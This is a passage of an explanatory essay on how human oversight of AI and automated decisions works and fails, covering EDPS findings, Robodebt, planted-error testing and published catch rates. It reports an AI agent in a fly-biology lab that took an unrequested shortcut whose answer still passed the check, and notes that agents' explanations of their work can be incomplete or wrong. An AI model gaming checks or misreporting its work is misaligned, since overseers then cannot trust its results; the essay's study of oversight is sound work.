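The people in the upper layers can be biased or careless too. Laux borrows a remedy from democratic theory, which keeps the offices of fallible officials but limits their power and holds them accountable. Reviewers would serve limited terms so they do not grow too close to the company they inspect. Several people would decide together, no single body would control everything, and anyone harmed could go to court. Laux accepts that these measures would not remove all risk from AI.

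### Mistaken assumptions and other human roles

A 2025 EDPS staff paper on oversight, which does not set the EDPS's policy, lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand over to a person when an unusual case arises. Seven concern how people and systems work together, including the beliefs that overseers have real authority and that explanations of the AI's output help them. Only three concern the overseers themselves: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. Most of the list is therefore about things that employers and designers could change.

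Even an overseer's bad intentions can come from the employer. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A better interface or more time would probably not have changed that.

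In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. Correcting errors is only one of nine roles they identify. A person can also keep a service going when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, or slow the process down. Less admirable roles include taking the blame and serving as proof that something was done.

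These roles need different working conditions. An officer whose job is to hear every claimant needs time for each of them, while one whose job is to correct errors should concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. Catching only a small share of errors is a serious failing in the second job but matters much less in the first. Crootof and colleagues, in a passage the EDPS quotes, warn that without such choices, combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", where slow people hold up the algorithm and the algorithm prevents careful judgement.

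### Fewer and larger decisions

Several design measures could improve error correction. One is to ask overseers for fewer decisions, because people who face constant requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

Trying to check everything can also discourage people before they tire. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where four groups of three people oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answers they thought the AI graded too generously. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many errors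 each approach caught.

People seem to engage with larger decisions, since Claude Code's users reject many of the plans it shows them. But nobody has published how often plan review catches errors, so the benefit of giving people fewer decisions is plausible but unproven. The EDPS warns that when overseers see only a sample of decisions, errors in the rest may go unnoticed, and that a review after a decision has taken effect comes too late for the person it harmed. It recommends checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

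### Evidence that does not come from the AI

An overseer who sees only an AI agent's result and the agent's description of its work can't easily tell whether it did the work properly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe seeing this in a biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research tasks. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer.

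Asking the agent to explain itself would not have been a reliable test, because agents' explanations can be incomplete or wrong. A full record of its actions is better evidence but may be too long to use. In a study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

A short check based on knowledge of the task can be more useful. In another test at the laboratory, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong. But the graph could look right even if every label was off by one video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. The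 scientists would need a different check to catch that mistake.

Passi and Singh's evidence is observational, and they did not compare catch rates with and without such checks. Real decisions in Allegheny County offer some support, because screeners there could still read the original records when the tool's scores were wrong. By contrast, explanations from the AI can make decisions worse. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

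### Planted errors with feedback

When a system is rarely wrong, overseers have little reason to stay alert and seldom find out what they missed. Airports address this with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments and then shows the screener whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) believes the method could also keep people who oversee automated decisions attentive.

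Laboratory research suggests why planting errors for overseers to catch might work. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by the same group indicated that rarity mostly affected response bias, making people less willing to report a tool. Planting errors should therefore raise an overseer's catch rate, but it may also lead to more false overrides. An employer would have to measure both to know whether the change had helped. The experiments involved visual search, so they can't show how large the effect would be for someone who reads an AI agent's proposals.

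The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones. Anthropic's test commands were more clearly dangerous than many of the actions its classifier had missed. An overseer who practised only on obvious cases could score well and still miss the less obvious ones. The planted errors must be harmless if the overseer accepts them, as they were in Anthropic's experiment.

### Practice without the system

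Regular work without the AI is meant to preserve the skills an overseer needs to judge its output or take over from it. The evidence that this would work is thin, because neither the simulator study of airline pilots nor the colonoscopy studies compared people assigned to regular practice with people who had none.

Such practice would also show an employer how accurate its staff currently are without help, which it needs to know to decide whether they or the system should handle a type of case. Practising on old cases with known answers puts nobody at risk, but a current patient whose doctor works without a good diagnostic tool may lose the benefit of it.

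Gaube and colleagues treat the loss of expertise as a result of how an organisation chooses to spend time and money. Employers usually buy an AI system to save staff time, so they are unlikely to pay for staff to practise their skills unless they are required to or expect to need those skills.

### Authority to disagree

An overseer who fears punishment may leave a known error in place. The EDPS says staff must be free to override a system without fear of consequences. Passi and Singh want organisations that deploy agents to specify who may stop one, withdraw its passwords, make it redo the work, or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They also want this to count as part of the job, with time set aside for it. Otherwise an overseer becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

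Neither source measured how protected authority affects results. Advisers in the Polish employment offices would probably have corrected more mistakes with protected authority, since their managers sometimes prohibited overrides. But the bail judges already had wide authority, and most of them used it badly. The case for protecting overseers' authority is therefore strongest where they have relevant information and the employer checks how their overrides turn out.

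If overseers have to justify their decisions only when they overrule the system, agreeing with it is always easier. Allegheny County's screeners, for example, had to justify turning away a "mandatory" case. An employer could reduce this imbalance by asking for a brief reason for every override and for a random sample of agreements.

### Published catch and false-override rates

People outside an organisation usually can't tell whether its human check works. According to the EDPS's summary, Laux proposes publishing the results of human oversight tests, among other measures. Anthropic published such results for its testers, and customers learn far more from the testers' catch rate than from a statement that a person approves each action. An organisation would also have to publish the false-override rate, since a catch rate alone can be misleading.

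Such figures would also help with the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because a regulator can learn much more from several hundred planted errors than from one missed error. Small tests are too imprecise. If overseers catch 12 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. If they catch 160 of 400, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%.

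None of these sources tests whether publishing the rates leads organisations to improve their oversight. Publication could also tempt them to make the test easier by planting obvious errors, since they can then report a high catch rate without catching many real mistakes. A regulator that relied on the figures would therefore need to choose the planted errors itself or have an independent auditor do so.
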